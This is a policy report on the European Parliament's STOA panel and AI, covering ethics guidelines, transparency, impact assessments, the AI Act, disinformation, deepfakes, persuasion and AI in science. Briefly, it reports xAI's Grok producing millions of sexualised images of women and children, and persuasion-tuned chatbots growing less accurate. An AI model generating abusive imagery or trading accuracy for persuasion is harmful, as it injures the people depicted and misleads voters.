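Bernd Stahl, coordinator of the EU-funded research project SHERPA, raised the separate problem of how to give developers incentives for ethical AI. Banning harmful products does not make useful ones profitable. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal, suggested at the workshop that governments could promote open science and data sharing, and could reward technologies once they show results instead of relying only on grants.

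In the STOA study *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2019) gave the clearest warning against "hasty legislation that could create more problems than it solves". The two researchers, from Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, wanted new rules only after a public debate and only where existing laws had proved insufficient.

### Do guidelines change conduct?

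The Commission's expert group published its final ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who had urged the EU to adopt an AI charter, was one of the group's 52 members. He attacked the guidelines in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* under the title "Ethics washing made in Europe". He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, industry members objected and the final text mentioned only "critical concerns". He argued that companies promote ethical debate to delay or prevent real regulation.

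Metzinger also conceded that the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject. In June 2019 the group partly met his criticism by recommending a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The AI Act now bans social scoring, but it excludes military systems and so does not restrict autonomous weapons.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Telling participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, had no observable effect on their answers. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, and a company that disciplines staff under its own code might get better results.

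STOA's second 2019 study, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency*, supports the same conclusion. Its research team, led by Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham, found that much of the industry's self-regulation was a reaction to bad publicity after journalists or whistleblowers had exposed a problem. This suggests that principles can matter when people outside a company scrutinize it.

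In the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020), Bird and colleagues compared the world's main ethical frameworks with the main ethical issues and found gaps over who shares in the benefits of AI and who bears responsibility for it. Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist then at Delft University of Technology and another member of the expert group, tried to turn the group's principles into procedures in *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy* (2020). She proposed a "data hygiene" certificate for the data behind a system, a statement of the system's purpose, and an ethical technology assessment, which the organisation would answer in an accountability report. According to the study's abstract, organisations would log their ethical decisions before deployment so that others could check them later. Van Wynsberghe acknowledged that small firms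 might struggle to afford this and that it was unclear what role ethicists should have.

The legal affairs committee favoured binding law in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). It described the expert group's principles as a good starting point but said they cannot guarantee fair conduct. It concluded that common ethical principles work only if they are also written into law and someone is responsible for checking compliance.

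### Is transparency feasible, and does it help?

Almost everyone at these events asked for transparency, but the two 2019 studies are cautious about it. Castelluccia and Le Métayer distinguish three ideas:

- Transparency means that the code, design documents, parameters and training data are available, though perhaps only to an auditor.
- Explainability means that someone also supplies understandable information about how the system reaches its results.
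- Accountability means that an operator has to justify its conduct and risks sanctions if the justification is inadequate.

Publishing source code helps few people, since most cannot read it. Even experts may be unable to explain why a system that learned from data reached a particular result. Koene and colleagues add that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct personal data from a published model, and that frequent updates make disclosures outdated. Publication can also help people cheat the system.

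It is often easier to find out how a system behaves than how it works. An auditor can change one detail of a loan application at a time, such as the applicant's postcode, and see which changes reverse the decision. This doesn't require access to the code, although it works better if the developer provides a test environment. Developers can also choose a simpler method from the start or build explanations into the system.

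Castelluccia and Le Métayer conclude that accountability protects individuals best, because the operator must prove that a system meets the requirements. They would give oversight agencies access to source code and, if necessary, training data. In other words, transparency to inspectors with legal powers is feasible and much more useful than transparency to the public. Kritikos (2019), in *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?*, presented the same conclusion to the Parliament.

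### A worked example: the algorithmic impact assessment

Koene's team recommended that every public authority carry out an impact assessment before it uses an algorithmic system. Suppose a city wants software that selects benefit claims for fraud checks. It first publishes its definition of "algorithmic system" and lets the public comment, so that people can see which software the rules cover. If the fraud software falls within the definition, seven steps follow:

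1. The city announces the software's purpose, intended use and timetable.
2. It examines the software for errors, bias and harm, consults the people most affected, and publishes the results with a plan to reduce the harm.
3. It publishes a plan for giving outside researchers continuing access to the system.
4. It explains the evidence in plain language and invites objections.
5. It deals with the objections and publishes the final assessment.
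6. It repeats the assessment regularly, because software and its uses change.
7. Residents can challenge the city if it fails to fix the problems they raised.

The second step involves a choice that engineers cannot make alone. For example, two districts might each have 10,000 claims, with fraud in 10 per cent of claims in the north and 5 per cent in the south. If the software catches 80 per cent of the fraud in both districts, and half of the claims it flags in each are fraudulent, it seems to treat the districts equally.

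In the north it flags 800 fraudulent claims and therefore also 800 honest ones, out of 9,000 honest claims. That is 8.9 per cent. In the south it flags 400 of each, and 400 out of 9,500 honest claims is 4.2 per cent. An honest claimant in the north is twice as likely to face an investigation. In general, the share of honest claims flagged is

*s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*,

where *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of fraud caught and *v* the share of flags that are correct. If *p* differs between the districts, an imperfect system that catches some fraud cannot have equal values of all three measures. The city has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and the assessment makes it do so in public.

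The obvious weakness is that the city is judging its own project. Residents may also lack the time to take part, and a supplier may refuse to reveal how its product works. Koene and colleagues propose to solve the last problem by making disclosure a condition of public contracts. Castelluccia and Le Métayer also recommend assessing software before it is used, but they would have the city consider the risks of not using it as well, since human fraud officers have biases too.

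Koene's team thought a universal duty on private companies would cost too much relative to the risk, so they proposed tiers. Systems that could do severe and irreversible harm would need an assessment, which a new regulator would audit in confidence. Providers of systems with medium, irreversible effects would accept strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved fault. Certification could reduce that liability.

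### Does regulation cost competitiveness?

The GDPR is the nearest precedent for binding AI law. In a study for STOA, Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia of the European University Institute examined how it affects AI. Under the GDPR, organisations should use personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one, and should collect no more than they need. Both principles seem to conflict with machine learning, because a developer often wants a huge dataset before knowing what patterns it contains. Sartor and Lagioia recommend treating the use of data to learn general correlations differently from its use to profile a particular person.

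Kritikos (2020) reports in *GDPR and AI* that the study by Sartor (2020) found that the GDPR does not substantially hinder AI if authorities interpret it sensibly, and does not put EU companies at a disadvantage. But Sartor also concluded that it gives companies too little guidance. Having to guess what a vague rule requires while facing heavy fines is itself a burden. The study is a legal analysis, so it can show that compliance is possible but not how much it costs.

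Economic evidence raises more concern about binding law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the regulation drove out about a third of them and that the arrival of new apps halved. The drop in new apps is hard to dismiss, although some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive and most were not AI products.

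Supporters of regulation reply that common rules also create business, because one EU law is cheaper to follow than 27 national ones and customers may prefer products they trust. Evas (2020), writing for the Parliament's research service in *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, argued that common rules could bring a strategic advantage. Boucher (2020), in *New STOA study on artificial intelligence*, wrote that Europe should "run its own AI race", with safeguards that reflect European values and law and a competitive market that includes smaller firms.

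None of this measures the effects of the AI Act. Its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so compliance with them cannot explain why Europe trails the United States and China, though the expectation of them may have discouraged some investment.

### Did STOA's work shape the AI Act?

The Act bans a few practices and puts detailed duties on high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models. For most other AI it encourages voluntary codes, so ethical principles still have a role where the law imposes few requirements. Several of the Act's provisions resemble proposals in the two STOA studies of 2019.

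| STOA proposal | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment before a public body uses a system | Article 27 requires one for most high-risk systems, from public bodies and some private users |
| Public comment on the assessment, and a right to challenge it | No equivalent, but public bodies register a summary of the findings |
| Access to code and data for oversight agencies | Authorities can obtain both, under conditions |
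| Compulsory certification in sensitive sectors | Outside checks for some systems, self-assessment for most high-risk uses |
| Strict liability for medium-risk systems | No equivalent in the Act |
| Legal protection for reverse engineering in the public interest | No equivalent |

A law's resemblance to STOA's proposals proves little about the panel's influence, because many organisations were proposing the same things. Boucher's June 2020 study alone contains over 100 measures, grouped under policy, technology and society, so almost any AI law would match at least one. It covers, for example, whether to write rules specifically for AI or to update laws that apply to everyone.

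Published documents do link STOA's studies to the Parliament's resolutions, though. STOA (2020) says its 2016 study of robots and other "cyber-physical systems" contributed to the Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics. The legal affairs committee's report of October 2020 lists five STOA publications in its references, including the 2019 accountability study and the March 2020 ethics study. The Parliament adopted the resulting resolution that month, and the Commission wrote in the memorandum to its April 2021 proposal that it had taken the resolution into account.

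So the chain of citations from STOA to the Act is weak. The committee's references appear in a long formal list that also includes the expert group's guidelines and the OECD's recommendation on AI. One of the five is *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, whose authors contradict each other. Personal links may have mattered more. Alexandra Geese, who drafted the internal market committee's opinion on the report, later sat on the STOA panel, and Ibán García del Blanco, who drafted the report itself, was on the programme of STOA's March 2021 workshop.

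Article 27 is the best candidate for a provision influenced by the STOA study. The Commission's proposal did not include the impact assessment that the article requires, and the Parliament added it in its negotiating position of June 2023. But the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, had published a very similar procedure in 2018, and two of its researchers helped to write the STOA study. Campaign groups were also pressing MEPs for an assessment. STOA may have helped to make the idea familiar, but the evidence does not show that the article came from its study.

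In its annual report for 2021, STOA claimed more generally that its events and publications had made a "substantial contribution" to debates on AI. The report lists the AI Act as a "relevant file" beside several projects, including a study of automation and work, but this shows only that the subjects overlap. The report also records that STOA's International Advisory Board discussed the proposed Act in June 2021.

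Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and from August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. Koene's team had warned in 2019 that even the first international standards on algorithms would take one and a half to four years.

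The amendment also tightened the law by banning AI "nudification" apps, according to The National Law Review (July 2026). But the city with the fraud software will not have to carry out an Article 27 assessment before December 2027. Until then, the city's main legal constraint is the GDPR, which already requires an assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people.

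## What does AI do to public debate, democracy and science?

Speakers at STOA's events have said that AI can inform citizens and speed up research, but that it could also damage shared facts, trust and scientific integrity. Many agreed with both points but disagreed over who should act. Several of their warnings are now old enough to compare with measurements.

### Who chooses the news?

The annual lecture of 21 November 2017 was about media. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bristol, explained that companies train their algorithms on "data in the wild", which people produce in everyday life. Most people's past behaviour is a good guide to what they will do next, so a platform can use it to choose news and adverts for each of them. Training on this data can also lead the algorithms to discriminate. Cristianini argued that the web had replaced the middlemen between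 people and information with an algorithm, rather than removing them. The University of Bristol's *STOA Lecture 2017* quotes him calling the result a medium "that looks back at us".

Eva Kaili, then STOA's chair, asked how people could judge the choices behind their newsfeeds without knowing how the algorithms made them. According to EU Reporter's *The hidden algorithms shaping our lives*, Michail Bletsas of the MIT Media Lab warned that transparency solves nothing without people who understand the technology, and said he was more afraid of naive leaders than of AI.

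*How should we manage media in the age of artificial intelligence?* (Boucher, Kritikos and Lawrie, 2017) reports a disagreement over who is responsible for filtering content. Michiel Kolman of the publisher Elsevier said that technology companies have a duty to filter out poor information and could learn from publishers, who combine software with human review. Richard Allan of Facebook asked why people accept spam filters but object to filtering other content, and whether industry or government should lead. The comparison with spam is weak because people agree far less about which political claims are misleading than about what counts as spam. Andreas Vlachos, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, suggested checking facts but perhaps not estimates and opinions. He added that people do not automatically prefer to believe fact-checked material.

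There is now experimental evidence that a feed can shift opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made users' views on several issues more conservative, but switching it off did not shift views in the opposite direction. Neither change significantly affected hostility between parties, which is evidence against the fear that feeds quickly polarise people.

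Chatbots have since become another middleman. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, most often with the sources. Newer models may do better, but Kolman's worry about quality applied to the assistants of 2025.

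### Should software remove false stories?

STOA published two studies of disinformation in March 2019. One of them, *Automated tackling of disinformation* (Alaphilippe, Gizikis and colleagues, 2019), surveyed the problem and the available tools. It replaced the term "fake news" with three others: misinformation, which is false but not meant to harm; disinformation, which is false and meant to harm; and malinformation, which is true but used to harm. Software that only checks facts will therefore miss malinformation and cannot distinguish disinformation from misinformation.

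Chris Marsden and Trisha Meyer, who wrote the other study, were more sceptical of automation. As Kritikos (2019) reports, they advised against rules that would push platforms towards more AI moderation without strong human review and appeals. They favoured media literacy, a variety of news outlets and labels about sources over software that quietly demotes stories. Alaphilippe's team also supported media literacy, but wanted public money for technological responses.

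Appeals matter because even an accurate program can flag mostly legitimate posts when disinformation is rare. Suppose one post in a thousand is disinformation and a program correctly classifies 99 per cent of both disinformation and legitimate posts. Among a million posts, it catches 990 of the 1,000 that are disinformation but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones, so about ten in every eleven flagged posts are legitimate. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives users the right to complain to the platform and take a dispute to an independent body, much as the study recommended.

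### Data, campaigns and voters

A campaign can learn a lot about voters, but they cannot see what it promises to other people. Ahead of the workshop "How to win elections" on 7 November 2018, the European Parliament (2018) argued that this makes it hard for voters to choose well and to hold politicians to account afterwards.

Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, gave the most pessimistic talk. He described a "Bermuda triangle" of behavioural science, machine learning and big data in which human autonomy disappears. His evidence came from a Delft study of the Dutch local elections in spring 2018, reported in van den Hoven and Hazenberg (2018), *How to Win Elections in the 21st Century*. All parties admitted to micro-targeting on Facebook, which means aiming adverts at narrow groups. YouTube searches for Dutch political content were three times more likely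 to turn up far-right populist material than material from any other ideology. Some accounts disappeared straight after the vote, which the researchers took as a sign of automation, and these accounts had done most to promote Geert Wilders' party.

These findings cover what voters could see but don't show how they voted. According to the same talk, Dutch trust in the media was very high and only 10 per cent of citizens reported coming across disinformation.

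The other speakers were less alarmed. Inès Levy of Liegey Muller Pons, a firm that advises campaigns, said that direct contact works better than mass communication and that this can mean conversations on the doorstep instead of targeted adverts. Her firm had used digital tools to organise a door-to-door "listening exercise" before the French presidential election. Kaili thought that people who want tailored news should be free to have it. David Stillwell, a Cambridge researcher who had studied messages matched to personality, called for a public archive of all adverts, as Boucher (2018) reports in *Can technology help to win elections?*

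Stillwell's idea has become law. EU rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, provide for a public archive of online political adverts and restrict the use of personal data to target them. Google and Meta stopped selling such adverts in the EU rather than comply.

In the annual lecture of 9 December 2020, Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School criticised "surveillance capitalism", her term for the business of turning private experience into data and selling predictions of what people will do. She argued that companies extract the data by hidden means and so know far more about people than people know about them, which gives them unequal power. She called this an "epistemic" coup. In EDRi's *Digital human rights and the future of democracy* (2020), she says that societies must invent laws and institutions to make digital technology compatible with democracy.

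Zuboff wanted laws against the extraction itself, along with formal "epistemic rights". *Surveillance capitalism and Europe's moral duty to shape a human-centric digital future* (Kritikos, 2021) reports that Kaili warned of "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, put more weight on education and on AI that people can explain. Zuboff's argument depends on both predicting behaviour and controlling it, which are different things.

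Two large experiments suggest that AI can persuade people, though not in the way the speakers of 2018 feared. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models. Tailoring arguments to the person added little. Training and instructions mattered more, especially instructions to pack in information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

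*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments conducted before real elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. These are big effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to a conversation, and a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot.

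### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or recording, made with AI, in which people seem to say or do things they never did. *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, a STOA study (van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues, July 2021), uses a similar definition. At the time, many programs used two competing neural networks. One produced fake images, the other tried to distinguish them from real ones, and the first was adjusted to make fakes that the second was less likely to detect. Detection is therefore inherently difficult, because forgers can train their programs against any detector they can get hold of. Compressing a video for social media also removes some of the traces that detectors rely on.

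The study divides its policy options by the stages of a deepfake's life:

| Dimension | Whom it concerns | Examples of options |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Makers of the software | Build labelling into the tools; treat them as high-risk AI |
| Creation | People who use the software | Allow fewer exceptions to labelling; ban some uses; seek agreements with foreign states |
| Circulation | Platforms | Detect, label and remove deepfakes, with appeals; slow their spread |
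| Target | Victims | Offer legal and psychological support; set rules for checking court evidence |
| Audience | Viewers | Provide ways to verify a video; teach media literacy; support journalism |

The European Parliament's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), a briefing on the options, adds institutional measures such as collecting data on deepfakes, bringing the total to 30. The division is useful because rules for AI software are not enough, since 3D animation can produce the same result without AI. An anonymous blackmailer also will not label a video, so the platform and the victim's lawyers matter more in that case. Some of the options conflict. For example, keeping the best detectors secret would make them harder to evade, but platforms could not use them widely.

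Van Huijstee and colleagues predicted that within five years, by mid-2026, harmful deepfakes would go from unlikely to moderately or highly likely. They were right about sexual abuse. Their study cited a Telegram chatbot that had "undressed" over 100,000 women. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, though some may show people who consented or who do not exist. The EU then banned "nudification" apps. The warning about fraud also came true. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

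The evidence on elections is weaker. The study warned that a fake would do the most damage if it appeared too late for its target to rebut it. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's 2024 election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. He found no sign that they had changed the results.

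Romania is the most serious case so far. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, partly because of the opaque use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign. The allegations mainly concerned coordinated promotion on TikTok, and the court did not establish how many votes this promotion had changed. There is still no good estimate of how many votes AI-generated disinformation has changed in any real election.

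Deepfakes could also do harm by making people doubt genuine recordings. In 2021, several MEPs came to believe they had spoken to a deepfake of an aide to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but the caller was probably a lookalike. The STOA study cites an experiment in which viewers who had been warned about deepfakes distrusted real and fake videos alike. It also warns of a "liar's dividend", the advantage politicians gain if they can dismiss true evidence as fake.

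In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) found in *The Liar's Dividend* that politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support if the report was in writing, but generally not if it was on video. They ran the experiments before convincing AI video became common, so video may no longer protect against such denials as well.

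### Public attitudes and generative AI

Generative AI learns patterns from large collections of material. A language model, for instance, builds a reply by repeatedly choosing what comes next. STOA held a workshop on public perceptions of AI on 14 November 2022, sixteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave most people their first experience of such a system.

S+T+ARTS's *Artificial intelligence public perspectives* (2022) set out the workshop's premise that the uptake of AI depends on acceptance, which depends on the stories people hear. STOA showed a short film it had made, *The Best Option*, and the programme included a historian of AI stories, an artistic director and a science journalist, but no survey. This was a strange way to find out what citizens think, and it risked treating their doubts as a problem of storytelling.

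For *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, plus a separate American sample. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent felt both equally. A median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. These results give some support to the claim by Ivars Ijabs, one of STOA's vice-chairs, that trust in generative AI requires regulation, but the survey did not test whether regulation creates trust.

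Ijabs made that claim at a workshop on generative AI on 7 November 2023. The speakers agreed that AI needs both investment and guardrails, and the second panel called for independent audits. Yordanka Ivanova of the European Commission explained why it is difficult to write a durable law for a technology that is still hard to define. EU governments wanted providers to pass on enough information for users to identify the level of risk, while the Parliament wanted duties that began with the design of the underlying models.

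García Higuera (2023), in *Generative AI*, mentions fake news, copyright, jobs and data governance, but no discussion of severe or long-term risks. His account is a summary and may omit a passing remark. The absence is still striking, because less than a week earlier 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. STOA had also held a workshop devoted to such dangers in 2017.

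### Does AI make science better or only faster?

The workshop of 29 April 2025 started from AI's successes, including its part in the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. STOA's programme also described how AI could harm science. In its scenario, language models make papers so easy to write that researchers publish more than anyone can read. Researchers then depend on AI summaries, journals use AI for peer review, and funders use it to assess grant applications. Eventually, AI systems exchange text with one another and scientists no longer have a real discussion.

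The first panel mostly wanted more AI. Maria Cristina Russo of the Commission described efforts to mobilise €200 billion of investment, and Francesca Campolongo of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, said that Europe does well in AI research but turns too little of it into innovation. The second panel was more concerned with integrity. Anita de Waard of Elsevier wanted universities and industry to work together on trust and reproducibility. Sebastián Ventura Soto, a computer scientist at the University of Córdoba, thought AI could help solve the problems it causes, while Elizabeth Gadd of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment called for better ways to evaluate research, as García Higuera reports. Gadd's proposal seems more fundamental, because scientists whose careers depend on the number of their papers will use any tool that produces more of them.

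Much of STOA's scenario has already happened. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that language models helped write at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts in 2024, based on words such as "delves" that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, had screened the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, and judged that AI had written 21 per cent of them entirely.

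These figures do not measure quality, because a polished abstract written with AI can still describe good research. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of about two million preprints, comes closer to measuring it. Scientists posted many more papers after they began using language models. More sophisticated prose tended to go with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in papers written with it. Editors therefore have more papers to read and can no longer use sophisticated prose as a rough sign of quality.

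AI may also narrow what scientists study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41 million papers and found that researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics nearly 5 per cent smaller. Ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, so AI is not necessarily the cause of their higher output.

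The optimists also have strong evidence. The mathematical results AI produced in 2026 are new knowledge, and proof-checking software can confirm such results without relying on a human reviewer. Most sciences have no equivalent of this software. Nobody has yet measured whether generative AI has made typical findings in fields such as medicine more or less reliable. At the end of the workshop, Lina Gálvez, a vice-chair of STOA, announced a study of open science and AI's effects on scientific exchange.

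### Can AI bring citizens closer to the EU?

STOA's workshop of 9 June 2026 considered AI as a tool for democracy. It drew on Bådum, Ladegaard and colleagues (2026), *EU civic engagement*, a STOA study that mapped 94 digital tools for citizen participation and examined 11 cases in depth. The study found that AI "has not yet shown an ability to radically change or improve" participation. Most tools use it behind the scenes, to translate, group or summarise contributions. The authors set four conditions for digital participation to have a real impact:

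- a clear link to a decision, with a timetable and feedback;
- staff and systems that can process what citizens send in;
- access for people with weak reading or computer skills, since most tools rely on text;
- public reporting on how contributions changed the outcome.

Bjørn Bedsted, one of the authors, told the workshop that institutional conditions matter far more than tools. Peter Mechels of the organisation Fedivariety agreed, and warned that without political commitment even the best platform becomes "democratic theatre". Marco Cappato, founder of the campaign group Eumans, put more emphasis on technology. *Digital technology and artificial intelligence...* (Schröter, 2026) reports his complaint that Italian campaigners on euthanasia had to collect signatures on paper in front of an official. Cappato has a point that a better tool would make signatures easier to collect, but it could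 not make a ministry read a citizens' proposal.

Bedsted welcomes AI translation, which could let citizens deliberate across the EU's languages, but objects to AI summaries of what citizens think. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Can digital tools revive European democracy?* (2026), he argues that participation means negotiating a result together. If software could negotiate for citizens, he says, it could replace politicians by the same logic.

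The Google DeepMind experiment in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) partly challenges this argument. Small groups in Britain gave their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a joint statement, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided. Because they could correct the draft, participants had more control than in the one-way survey that Bedsted criticises, though they never negotiated with each other directly. The experiment could not test the condition that Bedsted and Mechels considered most important, because no institution had promised to act on the statements.
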